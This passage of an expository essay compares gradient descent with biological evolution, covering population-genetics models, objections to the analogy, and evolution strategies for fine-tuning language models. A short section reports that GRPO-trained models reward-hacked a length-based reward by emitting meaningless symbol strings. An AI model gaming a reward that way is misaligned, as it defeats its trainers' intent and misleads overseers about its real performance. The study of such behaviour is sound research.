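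According to Grimmer, an earlier link between population genetics and SGD, by Kucharavy and colleagues, covers only plain SGD with a constant learning rate. The lineage approach covers many of the methods that stretch and turn the step, but Adam needs altering in two places. Adam sets its current learning rates partly from the current gradient. In a lineage, the modeller has to fix the width of the next group before a random draw determines the group's location, so the width can't depend on the slope there. Grimmer's remedy is to use only the gradients from earlier steps.

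Momentum is a bigger obstacle. If recent gradients have all pointed right and the parameters then reach flat ground, Adam keeps moving right for a while. A population on flat ground has no differences in fitness, so it can only drift. Grimmer's version widens the population along past gradients, which strengthens selection in that direction, but there is still no selection on flat ground. The widening gives the same push as ordinary momentum when the present gradient matches the past average.

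Grimmer tried the altered Adam on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test in which a narrow, curving ridge leads to a peak. Plain gradient ascent with noise had to use a V of about 3 millionths because the ridge is sharp. The mutation variance was about thirty times larger than V, and the lineage mostly wandered at random. Both Adam and the altered version climbed the ridge. The test has only two parameters, so it doesn't show how the altered method would perform on a large network.

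### SGD without the added noise

Ordinary SGD lacks the noise that drift adds, and minibatch noise doesn't replace it. In Grimmer's scheme, a minibatch is an environment that the whole generation shares, whereas drift differs between lineages.

When W is zero, the noise relation becomes V_next = V_now + μ², so ordinary SGD with a constant learning rate could represent only a population with no mutation. Without mutation, selection gradually reduces the population's initial variation, an effect that the simple form of the relation leaves out. On the loss x²/2, for example, a mutation-free population with an initial mean of 1 and variance of 0.01 reaches a mean of 0.5 after 100 generations, and its variance halves. Gradient descent with a constant learning rate of 0.01 reaches 0.37 in the same number of steps.

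A rising learning rate fits better. Many training runs begin with a warm-up, during which the rate increases, and this matches a mutating population if the rate rises by μ² at each step. The falling rates that engineers use later in training fit worst. Without added noise, only selection can narrow the population, so the curvature of the landscape would determine the schedule, not the programmer.

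The mismatch is less serious than it looks, because the strength of the loss's effect on fitness can be chosen freely. Let log fitness be −k times the loss. The learning rate is then kV, so with a larger k the same learning rate needs a narrower population and less noise. (β had a similar effect in the Metropolis scheme.) With k = 1, lowering the learning rate from 0.01 to zero adds noise with a total standard deviation of 0.1 per parameter, beyond what mutation contributes. With k = 10,000, the standard deviation is 0.001, but selection would be very strong, and a genotype with a loss only 0.001 lower would leave about 22,000 times as many offspring. Ordinary SGD is the limit as k goes to infinity and the variation in the population shrinks to zero.

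So the missing noise is a weak reason to deny that SGD resembles an evolving lineage. A stronger reason is that SGD takes its step without the births and deaths that would produce the same step in a population.

### How much a shared equation proves

The Price equation applies to every population because it only rearranges the definition of a change in an average. It doesn't require real parents, and Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, notes that the assignment of descendants to ancestors "can be entirely arbitrary". Frank (2018), in *The Price Equation Program*, relates the same identity to thermodynamics, mechanics and probability. Fitting the equation therefore doesn't make a process an instance of evolution, since drawing a ball from a bag fits it too.

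Some biologists think this generality makes the equation empty. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that to win you must score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner replies that a child who is new to football needs to know this. The equation defines selection, and predicting what selection will do requires more detailed models. In the first example, calculating the second generation already required assuming that each type would go on leaving the same number of offspring. Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, makes the general point that repeating the calculation over many generations requires further assumptions, such as a bell-shaped distribution of traits. Two processes that match in a single step may therefore still end up in different places.

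A related dispute concerns Hamilton's rule, a formula for when selection favours helping others. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025) argues that several versions of the rule are correct and completely general, so those properties alone cannot single one out. It adds that the terms must be meaningful, which requires separating the fixed features of a model from the current state of the population. Frank's M has difficulty meeting this requirement because it describes the state of the population in natural selection but is a fixed setting in SGD.

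Gardner's own definition of selection covers fewer cases than the algebra does. Under it, a covariance counts as selection only if one of its two quantities is a growth factor, the ratio of something's later share of the total to its earlier share. Natural selection also requires that the things with shares be organisms in a population and that the trait be heritable.

This lets us put an actual SGD step into the Price equation. In the first worked example of training, one step on the full data moved the parameter from 1 to 1.2. If the network is the parent and its updated version is the offspring, the population has one member. Its relative fitness is 1 and the variance is zero, so the selection term is zero and the entire change of 0.2 falls in the transmission term. The selection term would also be zero for a population of a thousand independent runs, since each run has one successor at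 every step.

In the mutation procedure, by contrast, a network at 1 and its mutant at 0.99 both exist until the program deletes one. Deleting the original lowers the average from 0.995 to 0.99, and selection accounts for the whole change.

Under a literal reading of the Price equation, then, SGD is change without selection. To move the step into the selection term, one has to supply a population, as Grimmer does, and this can be done in more than one way. Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* applies the same lineage equations to birds that learn to recognise predators. A genotype sets a network's starting parameters and learning method, and evolution adjusts these from one training run to the next. The training steps within a run represent what a single bird learns before it breeds.

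## What must be left out of evolution to make it match gradient descent?

Grimmer gets from evolution to SGD by tracking a whole population. Oliver Sourbut, who writes about AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), took a shorter route. Sourbut reduced selection to a series of contests between two individuals and proved that the result follows the gradient on average. Sourbut lists the simplifications the proof needs and acknowledges that none of them is wholly true of real evolution.

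### A parent, a clone and a mutant

In the model, a genome is a list of numbers of fixed length, and a fixed function gives every genome a score. Sourbut calls the score fitness, though it is closer to the designer's sense of the word than to the biologist's. Each generation has three stages:

1. A single parent leaves two offspring, a perfect clone and a mutant.
2. The mutant differs from the parent by a tiny random change, equally likely to point in any direction.
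3. One of the two becomes the next parent. A bigger advantage in score never lowers the mutant's chance of winning.

If the clone wins, the genome is the same as before and the contest repeats. A step happens only when a mutant wins, so the probability of a particular step ε is proportional to

m(ε) × s(Δ)

where m(ε) is the probability of the mutation, Δ is its effect on the score, and s(Δ) is the mutant's chance of beating the clone.

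Suppose the genome has two numbers, x and y, and the score rises by 2 for each unit of x and by 1 for each unit of y. Suppose also that only four mutations can occur, all equally likely, and that s(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), the heat bath rule with a score in place of a loss.

| Change in x | Change in y | Change in score | Mutant's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | +0.3 | 57.4% |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 52.5% |
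| −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 | 47.5% |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 | 42.6% |

The average winning step is 0.0099 in x and 0.0049 in y. The slopes are 2 and 1, so the average step points almost exactly along the gradient.

Every mutation has a mirror image that goes equally far uphill but the opposite way sideways. The two are equally likely to be selected, so their sideways parts cancel. A mutation and its exact opposite don't cancel, because the uphill one is selected more often. This argument holds for any sensible selection rule, whereas Whitelam and colleagues assumed a particular one. As in their results, evolution matches gradient descent only on average.

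### When fitness depends on who else is present

The model's scores never change. In nature, however, much of an organism's environment consists of other organisms, and a trait's value can depend on how many of them have it. Biologists call this frequency-dependent fitness.

In a population where a share c of individuals cooperate and the rest are selfish, suppose a cooperator leaves 1 + 2c offspring and a selfish individual leaves 2 + 2c. If everyone cooperates, everyone leaves three offspring. A selfish mutant then leaves about four, its descendants take over, and eventually everyone leaves two. Selection favours the fitter type in every generation, yet average fitness falls by a third. Gradient ascent on a fixed function can't produce such a fall if its steps are small enough, because every step raises the function's value.

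Frequency dependence can also maintain a mixture of types indefinitely. When males are scarce, parents who produce mostly sons have more grandchildren than average. Their advantage shrinks as males become more common, so neither sex takes over. In other cases the advantage cycles among types, each of which beats one rival and loses to another. Later winners need not be better than earlier ones in any lasting sense. Sourbut remarks, for example, that a chicken might not beat a velociraptor in a contest.

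For this reason Sourbut treats the match as holding only over periods too short for the population to change much, when the fitness landscape is nearly fixed and selection moves the population uphill on it. Sourbut thinks evolution over longer periods is more like training in which AI systems compete with one another. Ordinary SGD does not involve such competition.

Grimmer also excludes frequency dependence, because you can't follow one group at a time if its offspring depend on the mix of types in all the others. Changes from outside the population, such as a drought, can be included because they don't depend on which types are common.

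### Discrete genes and lopsided mutations

DNA is written in four chemical letters with no intermediate values, so it has no slopes, only differences between sequences. Grimmer replies that biologists have always used continuous mathematics for inherited traits, whatever happens at the molecular level. This reply works well for a trait like body size, to which many genes each contribute a little, but less well for a single mutation that disables a protein.

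Real mutations also aren't equally likely in every direction. If a trait is easier to damage than to improve, most mutations will make it worse. If three quarters of the mutations in the example lower x, the average winning step in x is about 0.04 downhill, because the bias in mutation outweighs selection for uphill mutants. Sourbut's proof would give a biased form of gradient descent in such cases.

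Requiring mutations to be tiny also removes an effect that biologists call "survival of the flattest". Experiments with digital organisms have shown that high mutation rates can favour a broad, low fitness peak over a narrow, high one, because mutations tend to reduce fitness more on the narrow peak. The effect vanishes as mutations shrink, because the gradient at a single point contains no information about how broad a peak is. *GO-EA in the light of SGD* (Kucharavy et al., 2023) connects evolutionary algorithms with the flatness of the minima that training reaches, and Grimmer describes this as an analogue of survival of the flattest. SGD may therefore share this feature of evolution, but Sourbut's proof leaves it out, so showing it takes separate evidence.

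### Many mutations at once

Sourbut extends the proof to a population of any size by assuming that mutations are very rare. Each one either spreads to the whole population or dies out before the next appears, so there is still only one contest at a time.

Real populations carry many mutations at once. Suppose one bacterium acquires a mutation that makes it divide 10% faster, and another acquires a different mutation that makes it divide 8% faster. If the bacteria never exchange genes, the two lineages compete, and the faster one eventually drives out the other along with its useful mutation. Biologists call this clonal interference. Gradient descent would use both improvements, because it adjusts every parameter at each step.

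Sex reduces the waste, because offspring can inherit one mutation from each parent. Sourbut uses this in another version of the argument, in which individuals mix their genes so thoroughly that each mutation spreads or disappears according to its own effect on fitness. Mutations that increase fitness are more likely to spread, and their effects add up, so the population as a whole follows the gradient.

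This version of evolution requires mutations whose effects are too small to interfere with one another. In real genomes, two mutations that are harmful separately may be useful together, and sexual reproduction can separate them. Grimmer says that the geneticist Sewall Wright, who worked on livestock for the US Department of Agriculture, favoured breeding cattle in many small herds rather than one large one. Keeping the herds apart protected good combinations of genes, although Wright had no control group to show that the method worked better.

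Grimmer's asexual populations avoid the problem. Of the two ways to follow the gradient in a varied population, Grimmer's works only if genes never mix, while Sourbut's works only if they mix thoroughly. A sexual population whose genes work in combinations meets neither condition.

### Populations that split

Thorough mixing also rules out speciation, the splitting of one population into several that no longer interbreed. In the comments on *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, by So8res (2023), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist considers this a serious omission.

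The objection concerns saddle points, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, as at a mountain pass. Suppose the score is x² − y² and a population is clustered around x = 0, y = 0. Individuals slightly to the left gain by moving further left, and those slightly to the right by moving further right. The population splits, and its average stays at zero, where hardly any individuals remain. A single run of gradient ascent would go either left or right. According to nostalgebraist, a population on a neural network's landscape would soon spread into many separate strands, like dye in water, and resemble a collection of gradient-descent runs more than a single run.

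Sourbut found this objection puzzling because speciation is one of the things that distinguish evolution from gradient descent, so a model meant to match gradient descent ought to leave it out. That is a fair defence of the model as a model of SGD, but accepting it means granting that a real population on the same landscape could behave quite differently.

Grimmer gives an example of how a population can differ from its average genotype. A population spreads through a maze with lethal walls and advances up both arms of a U-shaped corridor. Its average genotype is then inside the wall between the arms, where nothing can live. If members of the groups in the two arms mated, many of their offspring might land there too.

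### Two kinds of noise

Nostalgebraist also objects that "stochastic" in SGD refers specifically to the random sampling of data, which produces a particular pattern of errors.

The earlier training example, with data points (1, 3) and (1, 1), illustrates this if we replace the single parameter w with the sum of two parameters, a + b, both starting at 1. The model predicts 2 for both points, which is the best it can do, and the average gradient is zero. A minibatch containing only (1, 3) gives both parameters a gradient of −2, and one containing only (1, 1) gives both a gradient of +2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update moves both parameters to 1.2 or both to 0.8. They always have the same gradient, so they remain equal however long training continues.

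In Sourbut's model, a mutation that raises a and lowers b is as common as one that raises both. The slope is zero, so for tiny mutations neither has an advantage. Over many steps a and b drift apart, and selection doesn't stop them as long as their sum stays near 2. The mutation procedure eventually produces networks like the one with a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, which SGD never produces from this starting point.

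Sourbut liked the example but replied that a richer model of evolution could also have correlated noise. Individuals live in different environments, which could act like different training examples, and geneticists find many correlations between traits.

The reply works for some models, but in Sourbut's own model, drawing a new environment for each contest doesn't produce the correlation. A tiny mutation that raises both a and b helps when the environment is (1, 3) and hurts almost equally when it is (1, 1). With random draws and the table's rule for choosing winners, it wins half of its contests overall, just like a mutation that raises a and lowers b. The correlation appears if one environment lasts for several steps, or if a whole population faces it together, as in Grimmer's scheme. Even then, blind mutation or drift adds uncorrelated noise.

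Kucharavy and colleagues find a different counterpart for evolutionary chance in noise added to SGD. *GO-EA in the light of SGD* treats this noise as equivalent to the effect of population size, which suggests a role for drift. But adding noise uniformly doesn't reproduce the pattern that comes from particular training examples, such as the one that keeps a and b equal.

### How close a match counts as equivalence

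The length of the steps was also in dispute. Plain SGD multiplies the gradient by a learning rate that does not depend on the gradient. Sourbut's proof allows many rules for choosing the winner, and under some of them the learning rate does depend on the gradient. For this reason, nostalgebraist rejected the word "equivalence" and asked when, if ever, the rate would be constant.

For tiny mutations there is a simple answer. If the mutant's chance of winning changes smoothly with its advantage, the average step is

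σ² × s′(0)/s(0) × gradient

where σ is the typical size of a mutation in each coordinate, s(0) is the mutant's chance of winning with no advantage, and s′(0) is the rate at which this chance rises as it gains one. None of these depends on the gradient, so the learning rate is constant. In the two-number example it is 0.01 × 0.25/0.5 = 0.005, and multiplying by the slopes of 2 and 1 gives 0.01 and 0.005, close to the averages found above. If the higher score always wins, the result is again normalised gradient descent, and the rate does depend on the gradient. So it is possible to meet the objection about step size by choosing a smooth rule, but this does nothing about the noise.

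Sourbut regards both differences as minor. Engineers routinely use methods that alter the step size, such as Adam, and Sourbut doubts that the choice among them affects the conclusions people want to draw from the analogy. But nostalgebraist sees the variety of methods as evidence that the details matter, since nobody would keep inventing new ones if they all did the same thing. Adam trains networks much faster than SGD, and the two find solutions with different characteristics.

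The proof may not be very surprising. The mutations favour no direction, so only the gradient could single one out, and almost any method that tests tiny, symmetrical changes would have to follow the gradient. As nostalgebraist points out, by a standard this loose, nearly all optimisers are equivalent unless they explicitly calculate curvature.

Sourbut later claimed only that the simplified models belong to the broad family of stochastic gradient methods, and acknowledged not having shown that the noise matches. *Genes did misalignment first* makes a stronger claim, describing the result as giving conditions under which "the same inputs will lead to the same outputs under both algorithms". The table above shows a counterexample, in which the model can take any of four steps from the same starting point and none of them is the gradient step.

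### What carries over to SGD

Even a perfect proof would show only that evolution behaves like gradient descent when features such as frequency dependence and speciation are left out. It wouldn't show that gradient descent has those features.

Sourbut's simplified model of evolution and gradient descent both improve through small changes, without looking far ahead, and both can get stuck at a local optimum when a better one exists. An argument about AI that uses only these properties can rely on Sourbut's proof. But in the example of the cooperative population, selfishness spread because selfish individuals did well among cooperative ones, and Sourbut had to exclude this kind of interaction to derive the gradient. Anyone who expects SGD to favour selfishness for the same reason needs to show that a similar interaction occurs in training. In the discussion under So8res's essay, the commenter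 1a3orn questioned more broadly whether the analogy predicts anything apart from doom.

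## How well does the match hold in large networks?

The examples so far had one or two parameters, so a random mutation had a fair chance of pointing roughly downhill. In a network with millions of parameters, almost every mutation is nearly at right angles to the gradient. Small mutations still follow the gradient on average, but it takes far more trials to distinguish that average from the noise.

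### The cost of dimension

A direction in a space of N parameters is a list of N numbers whose squares add up to 1. If we choose the axes so that the first one lies along the gradient, the first number is the cosine of the angle between the direction and the gradient, which is 1 when they are parallel and 0 when they are perpendicular. A random direction is equally likely to point any way, so each squared number averages 1/N, and the cosine is typically about 1/√N in size.

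| Number of parameters | Typical cosine | Corresponding angle |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 84.3° |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 89.4° |
| 1 billion | 0.00003 | 89.998° |

In a network with a billion parameters, a random step of length 1 moves only about 0.00003 up or down the slope, and the rest of the step is sideways.

In a large network, about half of all small random steps still reduce the loss, but few reduce it steeply. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) gives a formula for the share of directions that lie within a given angle of the gradient. In two dimensions, one random direction in six is within 30 degrees. In three dimensions it is one in 15, and in 100 dimensions about one in 10³¹.

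Testing several directions and keeping the best one helps only a little. In 10,000 dimensions, the best of 20 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.019 with the gradient, so the angle between them is still about 89 degrees.

### A limit theorem and a digit classifier

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic start from a model of adaptation developed by the biologists Gillespie and Orr. In this model, a population is already well adapted when its environment changes, so most mutations are useless or harmful and helpful ones are rare extremes. Selection is strong and, as in Sourbut's extended proof, mutations spread or die out one at a time. The corresponding algorithm tries random changes to a network's parameters, scores each one separately, and keeps the best.

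The theorem concerns a single minibatch. Suppose no change may be longer than some small distance d, and the loss is close to a straight slope over that distance. The best possible change is then a step of length d directly along the gradient. As the program samples more random changes, the expected gap between the best one it finds and that step approaches zero.

This theorem is stronger than the small-mutation proof in that it covers the minibatches SGD uses, and the step itself converges, not just an average over many runs. But it needs an enormous number of samples. Based on their formula, Kucharavy and colleagues consider it unrealistic for the step to come within even 30 degrees of the gradient in more than 100 dimensions.

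They argue that training is easier in practice because SGD's own steps vary in direction. They froze a partly trained digit-recognition network with about 10,000 parameters and compared the updates that different minibatches would produce. With four images per batch, the most common angle between two updates was 80 degrees. The training set of 60,000 images contains 15,000 such batches, so there might be thousands of acceptable directions. They inferred that 10 to 100 random samples per step should be enough to find one close to an acceptable direction.

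The arithmetic doesn't support this inference. The cosine of 80 degrees is 0.17, about 17 times what is typical for random directions in 10,000 dimensions. A random direction has less than one chance in 10⁶⁰ of coming within 80 degrees of any of 15,000 given directions. If each minibatch update is the full gradient plus independent noise, two updates 80 degrees apart are each only about 65 degrees from the full gradient.

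With 20 samples per step and settings copied from SGD, the algorithm still trained a network with 9,854 parameters to over 60% accuracy in 800 steps, where guessing would give 10%. A simpler explanation than a match with SGD is that the best of 20 random changes usually lowers the loss slightly, and 800 slight improvements add up. The accuracy is also modest for this task, since the mutation runs described earlier reached about 95% with a network of similar size. The experiment therefore shows that random search can make progress in about 10,000 dimensions, but not that its steps resemble SGD's.

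### Survival of the flattest

If single steps are mostly noise, the noise may affect where a search ends up. One such effect is survival of the flattest, which Sourbut's proof leaves out. Suppose a fast-breeding type leaves three offspring and a robust type leaves two. Any mutation kills an offspring of the fast type, but only one in ten kills an offspring of the robust type. If 10% of offspring mutate, the fast type has 2.7 survivors per parent and the robust type has 1.98, so the fast type takes over. If half mutate, the fast type has 1.5 and the robust type has 1.9, so the robust type takes over.

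On a fitness landscape, the fast type sits on a high, narrow peak and the robust type on a lower, broader one. In this example, the advantage switches at a mutation rate of about 36%. *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* calls such a point a critical mutation rate. *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms* describes the experiments mentioned earlier, in which Wilke and colleagues competed digital organisms adapted to a high mutation rate against relatives adapted to a low one.

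A possible counterpart in neural networks is that minibatch noise might move a network out of a sharp minimum of the loss more easily than out of a flat one, where the loss stays low when the parameters change slightly. Some researchers have proposed that this is why SGD finds networks that generalise (perform well on new data), but others have found counterexamples.

Kucharavy and colleagues compared networks in flat and sharp minima. They trained each network on eight of the ten digits and then revealed the other two. The networks in flatter minima performed better on the digits they already knew, but they did no better on the new digits and learned them no faster. They also coped better with corrupted images. Kucharavy and colleagues suggest that these networks had redundant ways of recognising the same digit, much as a robust genome can tolerate damage.

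This is a reasonable interpretation, but the experiment did not isolate flatness. The flat-minimum networks trained on batches of four images instead of 128, with parts of the input images and of the networks' internal signals randomly deleted. Training on damaged images could by itself explain their resistance to damaged images. With enough noise, SGD may well favour robust solutions, as evolution does, but this evidence is weak and gives no reason to expect that robust networks will also generalise better.

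### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) reduce the cost of dimension by averaging. The program keeps one central network. In each round it makes n copies, adds different random noise to each copy's parameters, and scores them all. It then moves the centre towards the copies that scored well and away from the ones that scored badly:

θ_next = θ_now + α × (Z₁ε₁ + … + Zₙεₙ)/n

Here α is the learning rate, εᵢ is the direction of the noise in copy i, and Zᵢ is that copy's score in standard deviations above or below the average. The noise added to the copy is σεᵢ, so σ sets how widely the copies spread around the centre. With two copies, if copy 1 scores higher, then Z₁ = 1 and Z₂ = −1, and the centre moves by α(ε₁ − ε₂)/2. The program then discards every copy and makes new ones around the new centre.

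Each random change that helps has a small part that lies along the gradient. Averaging many such changes keeps this part while the sideways parts partly cancel, so the cosine with the gradient grows roughly as the square root of the number of changes averaged. Kucharavy and colleagues think averaging is likely to be counterproductive, because the helpful changes in their experiments were as close to perpendicular to one another as any random pair. But changes that are nearly perpendicular can still share a small part along the gradient.

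Interest in the method revived in 2017, when Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train networks with over a million parameters. The networks played Atari games and controlled simulated robots about as well as networks trained with gradients. To find out why it worked, Zhang, Clune and Stanley applied it to recognising handwritten digits, where the true gradient is easy to compute (*On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, 2017). With a network of 3.27 million parameters and 10,000 copies per step, the correlation between the ES step and the minibatch gradient was only 3.9%. Even so, the network reached 96.99% accuracy after 2,000 steps, compared with 98.69% for training with computed gradients.

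Raising the correlation to 20% took about 274,000 copies. This fits the square-root rule, since 27 times as many copies gave about five times the correlation.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with computed gradients, adding enough noise to lower the correlation to the same level. Its accuracy followed the ES curve almost exactly, including small ups and downs that came from the minibatches both runs shared. With a small σ, evolution strategies therefore behave very much like SGD with extra noise. Over a longer run of 40,000 steps, SGD with added noise reached 98.39% accuracy at a correlation of 4% and 98.99% at 20%, compared with 99.11% without added noise.

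The resemblance fades as σ grows, because ES improves the average score of the cloud rather than the score of the network at its centre. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) illustrated this with a doughnut-shaped landscape, where fitness is high on the ring and zero in the hole. A wide cloud settled with its centre in the hole, since most of its members then lay on the ring. A very narrow cloud stopped at the edge of the hole, as gradient ascent did.

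Lehman and colleagues found a similar difference in networks with about 167,000 parameters that made a simulated humanoid walk. They added random noise to the parameters of networks with roughly equal skill. Networks trained by ES kept significantly more of their performance than those trained by a gradient-based method or by a genetic algorithm, which selects the best mutants as parents. This is close to survival of the flattest, except that robustness is part of what ES directly optimises. The gradient-trained networks were also more robust than the genetic algorithm's, even though their training never involved random changes to the parameters. Robustness is therefore not a reliable sign that evolution produced a network.

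### Fine-tuning language models

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used evolution strategies to fine-tune language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning means training an already capable model further on a particular task. They used only 30 noisy copies of the model per step. Until recently, most researchers assumed that evolution strategies would fail on networks with billions of parameters.

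The main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. ES scored higher on all seven models than two reinforcement-learning methods that use gradients. One of these, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and adjusts the model to make the better answers more likely. On the largest Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, ES reached 66.8%, compared with 55.1% for the better of the two gradient methods.

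Later comparisons were less favourable to evolution strategies. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, repeated the task with two of the same models and found that GRPO did better on both. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, used a newer model and found that the two methods performed similarly. The table gives the percentage of Countdown problems solved.

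| Comparison | Model | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 37.3 | 14.8 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 53.0 | 56.4 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 16.8 | 14.5 |
| Abdi and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 15.2 | 37.6 |
| Hoy and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 78.6 | 74.5 |

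GRPO's score on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model differs by more than 40 points between the first two rows. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO software, its settings or the scoring may explain this. Because the gap is so large, the table can't establish which method is better in general, but it shows that a population of 30 can compete with gradient-based training on models of this size.

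Pre-training, in which a model learns language from scratch, seems to require far more copies. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, used populations of up to 1,048,576 to train a small language model whose parameters are whole numbers. They greatly reduced the computation by building the noise for each grid of parameters from two short lists of random numbers. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculate that this shortcut loses little accuracy, adding only 0.098% to the sampling variance in a layer 4,096 units wide, if the landscape is close to a straight slope.

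The largest population predicted text better than a network trained with SGD, with an error of 3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, but used about 180 times as many GPU-hours. The two networks had different designs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method. A population of two did much worse than the larger ones on the same data.

Sarkar and colleagues also fine-tuned much larger models. On Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35% with their method and 23% with GRPO, given the same hardware and time. A 14-billion-parameter model improved from 13% to 30% on competition mathematics problems from 2024.

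### Reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues also found a difference in behaviour. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to that of the shortest correct answer. Nonsense of the right length would therefore earn the full reward. Some of the GRPO models did produce short strings of meaningless symbols, which is reward hacking, or scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the reward. The ES models earned similar rewards but never did this.

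GRPO also stopped hacking when the training included a strong enough penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour, but ES needed no such penalty. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the cloud of noisy copies protects ES, because a hack usually depends on precise parameter settings and most of the copies would fail to carry it out. Their experiment didn't test this explanation directly, and even if it is right, the cloud wouldn't protect against a hack that survives small changes to the parameters. The evidence comes from one model and one simple task, with four runs per setting, so it is too early to conclude that evolutionary methods are generally less prone to hacking.

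### Similar scores from different weights

GRPO and ES reached similar scores on Countdown but changed the network very differently. Hoy and colleagues measured the straight-line distance between the network's 4 billion parameters before and after training on Countdown. The distance was 1.00 for GRPO and 87 for ES. GRPO left about 88% of the parameters almost unchanged, compared with about 4% for ES. The two changes were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.0001.

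Most of the ES movement was a random walk. In the formula for an ES step, the expected movement along the gradient doesn't depend on the number of parameters, and with the settings that Hoy and colleagues used it was at most 0.00075 per step. The sideways movement grows with the number of parameters and was about 8.7 per step. Sideways steps point in unrelated directions, so 100 of them add up to √100 times one step, or about 87, which agrees with the measured distance.

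ES can learn with only 30 copies because nearly all sideways directions make little difference to the task, so the random walk hardly affects the score, while the tiny movements along the gradient accumulate. The parameters a and b drifted apart under mutation in the earlier example for the same reason.

Hoy and colleagues also tested networks on the straight line between the ES and GRPO solutions, and these performed about as well as the two endpoints. The two methods had apparently reached different parts of the same broad region of good solutions, at least for the trained tasks.

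Directions that don't matter for one task may matter for another. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning. With ES, the Countdown score stopped improving after about 200 steps, but the HellaSwag score kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, the HellaSwag score stayed steady.

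Hoy and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they trained a model on four tasks, one after another. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% under ES and rose to 78.3% under GRPO. However, its score on a test of following instructions rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 under GRPO. With 300 training steps per task, ES clearly degraded the skills the model had learned earlier, but with 100 steps it remained comparatively stable. Forgetting is therefore a risk with small populations, but its severity depends on the settings.

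Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the landscape, the expected step of evolution strategies approaches the gradient if σ shrinks faster than 1/√N as the number of parameters N grows. The copies lie about σ√N from the centre, so this condition shrinks the cloud until the landscape is nearly linear across it. In the experiment by Hoy and colleagues, that distance was about 95, nearly a hundred times as far as GRPO moved the model in its entire Countdown run. The expected step would still follow the gradient at that distance if the landscape had constant curvature, but no one has shown that a language model's landscape does over such distances.

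Outside these limits, the two methods produce different networks, even when they reach the same score. GRPO is not plain SGD, so some of the measured differences may come from its other features, but the random walk comes from ES itself. A population of about a million copies instead of 30 would cut this drift from 87 to about 0.5, less than GRPO's total movement, according to Hoy and colleagues' formula. Each step would then require about 35,000 times as many evaluations.

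## Does a training run contain a population that reproduces?

Evolution strategies create an actual population of noisy copies of a network, which the program later deletes. SGD keeps only one network, so anyone who calls it Darwinian selection has to identify some other population. That population might consist of the successive versions of the network, the slightly different networks it could have become, the circuits inside it, or the outputs it produces during reinforcement learning.

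Lewontin's conditions include both survival and reproduction, so it's unclear whether survival alone is enough. Godfrey-Smith defines evolution by natural selection more strictly, as change in a population due to variation among its members that causes them to reproduce at different rates and that their offspring inherit. If a disease kills more brown beetles than green ones, the population becomes greener, but under this definition it hasn't evolved by natural selection until the survivors breed. Godfrey-Smith admits that the exact boundary is partly a matter of choice. His definition doesn't require variation to be random, so SGD isn't ruled out just because its changes aren't blind.

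### Successive versions of one network

Each training step changes a large network very little, so each version closely resembles the one before. That provides plenty of heredity, but only one version exists at a time, so there is no variation among coexisting versions.

The versions of the model in a training run differ, but each has exactly one successor, whether its loss is high or low. This is true even if the whole history of the run is treated as a population spread out over time. Successive versions resemble each other more the way a person at 40 resembles the same person at 39 than the way a child resembles a parent.

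In *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012) classify search methods partly by how many candidates they keep. Hill-climbing, such as the mutation procedure that accepts no harmful changes, never holds more than two. A robot could do it by walking around on a mountainside, without reproducing. SGD holds only one candidate. Fernando and colleagues also mention, as a benefit of real reproduction, that an unmutated parent can survive while its mutated offspring are tested. SGD has no parent to return to after a bad step unless an engineer has saved a copy.

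### Networks that SGD never builds

The gradient predicts the effect of a small change in any direction, so perhaps SGD selects the best of all the networks one small step away. These networks would vary, and each would inherit nearly all of the current network's parameters.

The program neither builds nor scores networks with slightly different weights. In the first worked example of training, it calculated the slope at w = 1 from a formula, without trying w = 0.99 or w = 1.01. Networks that never exist can't leave offspring, and neither can the hypothetical lineages in Grimmer's construction. Fernando and colleagues similarly point out that nothing replicates when a computer solves an equation for competing molecules.

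This way of counting would also make far too many processes count as selection. A ball on a hillside rolls in the steepest direction, and one could say that this direction was selected over all the others. The philosopher David Hull says in *A Mechanism and Its Metaphysics* that a general account of selection must cover biological evolution, the immune system and cultural learning, but must exclude balls rolling down inclined planes.

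### Circuits that compete inside a network

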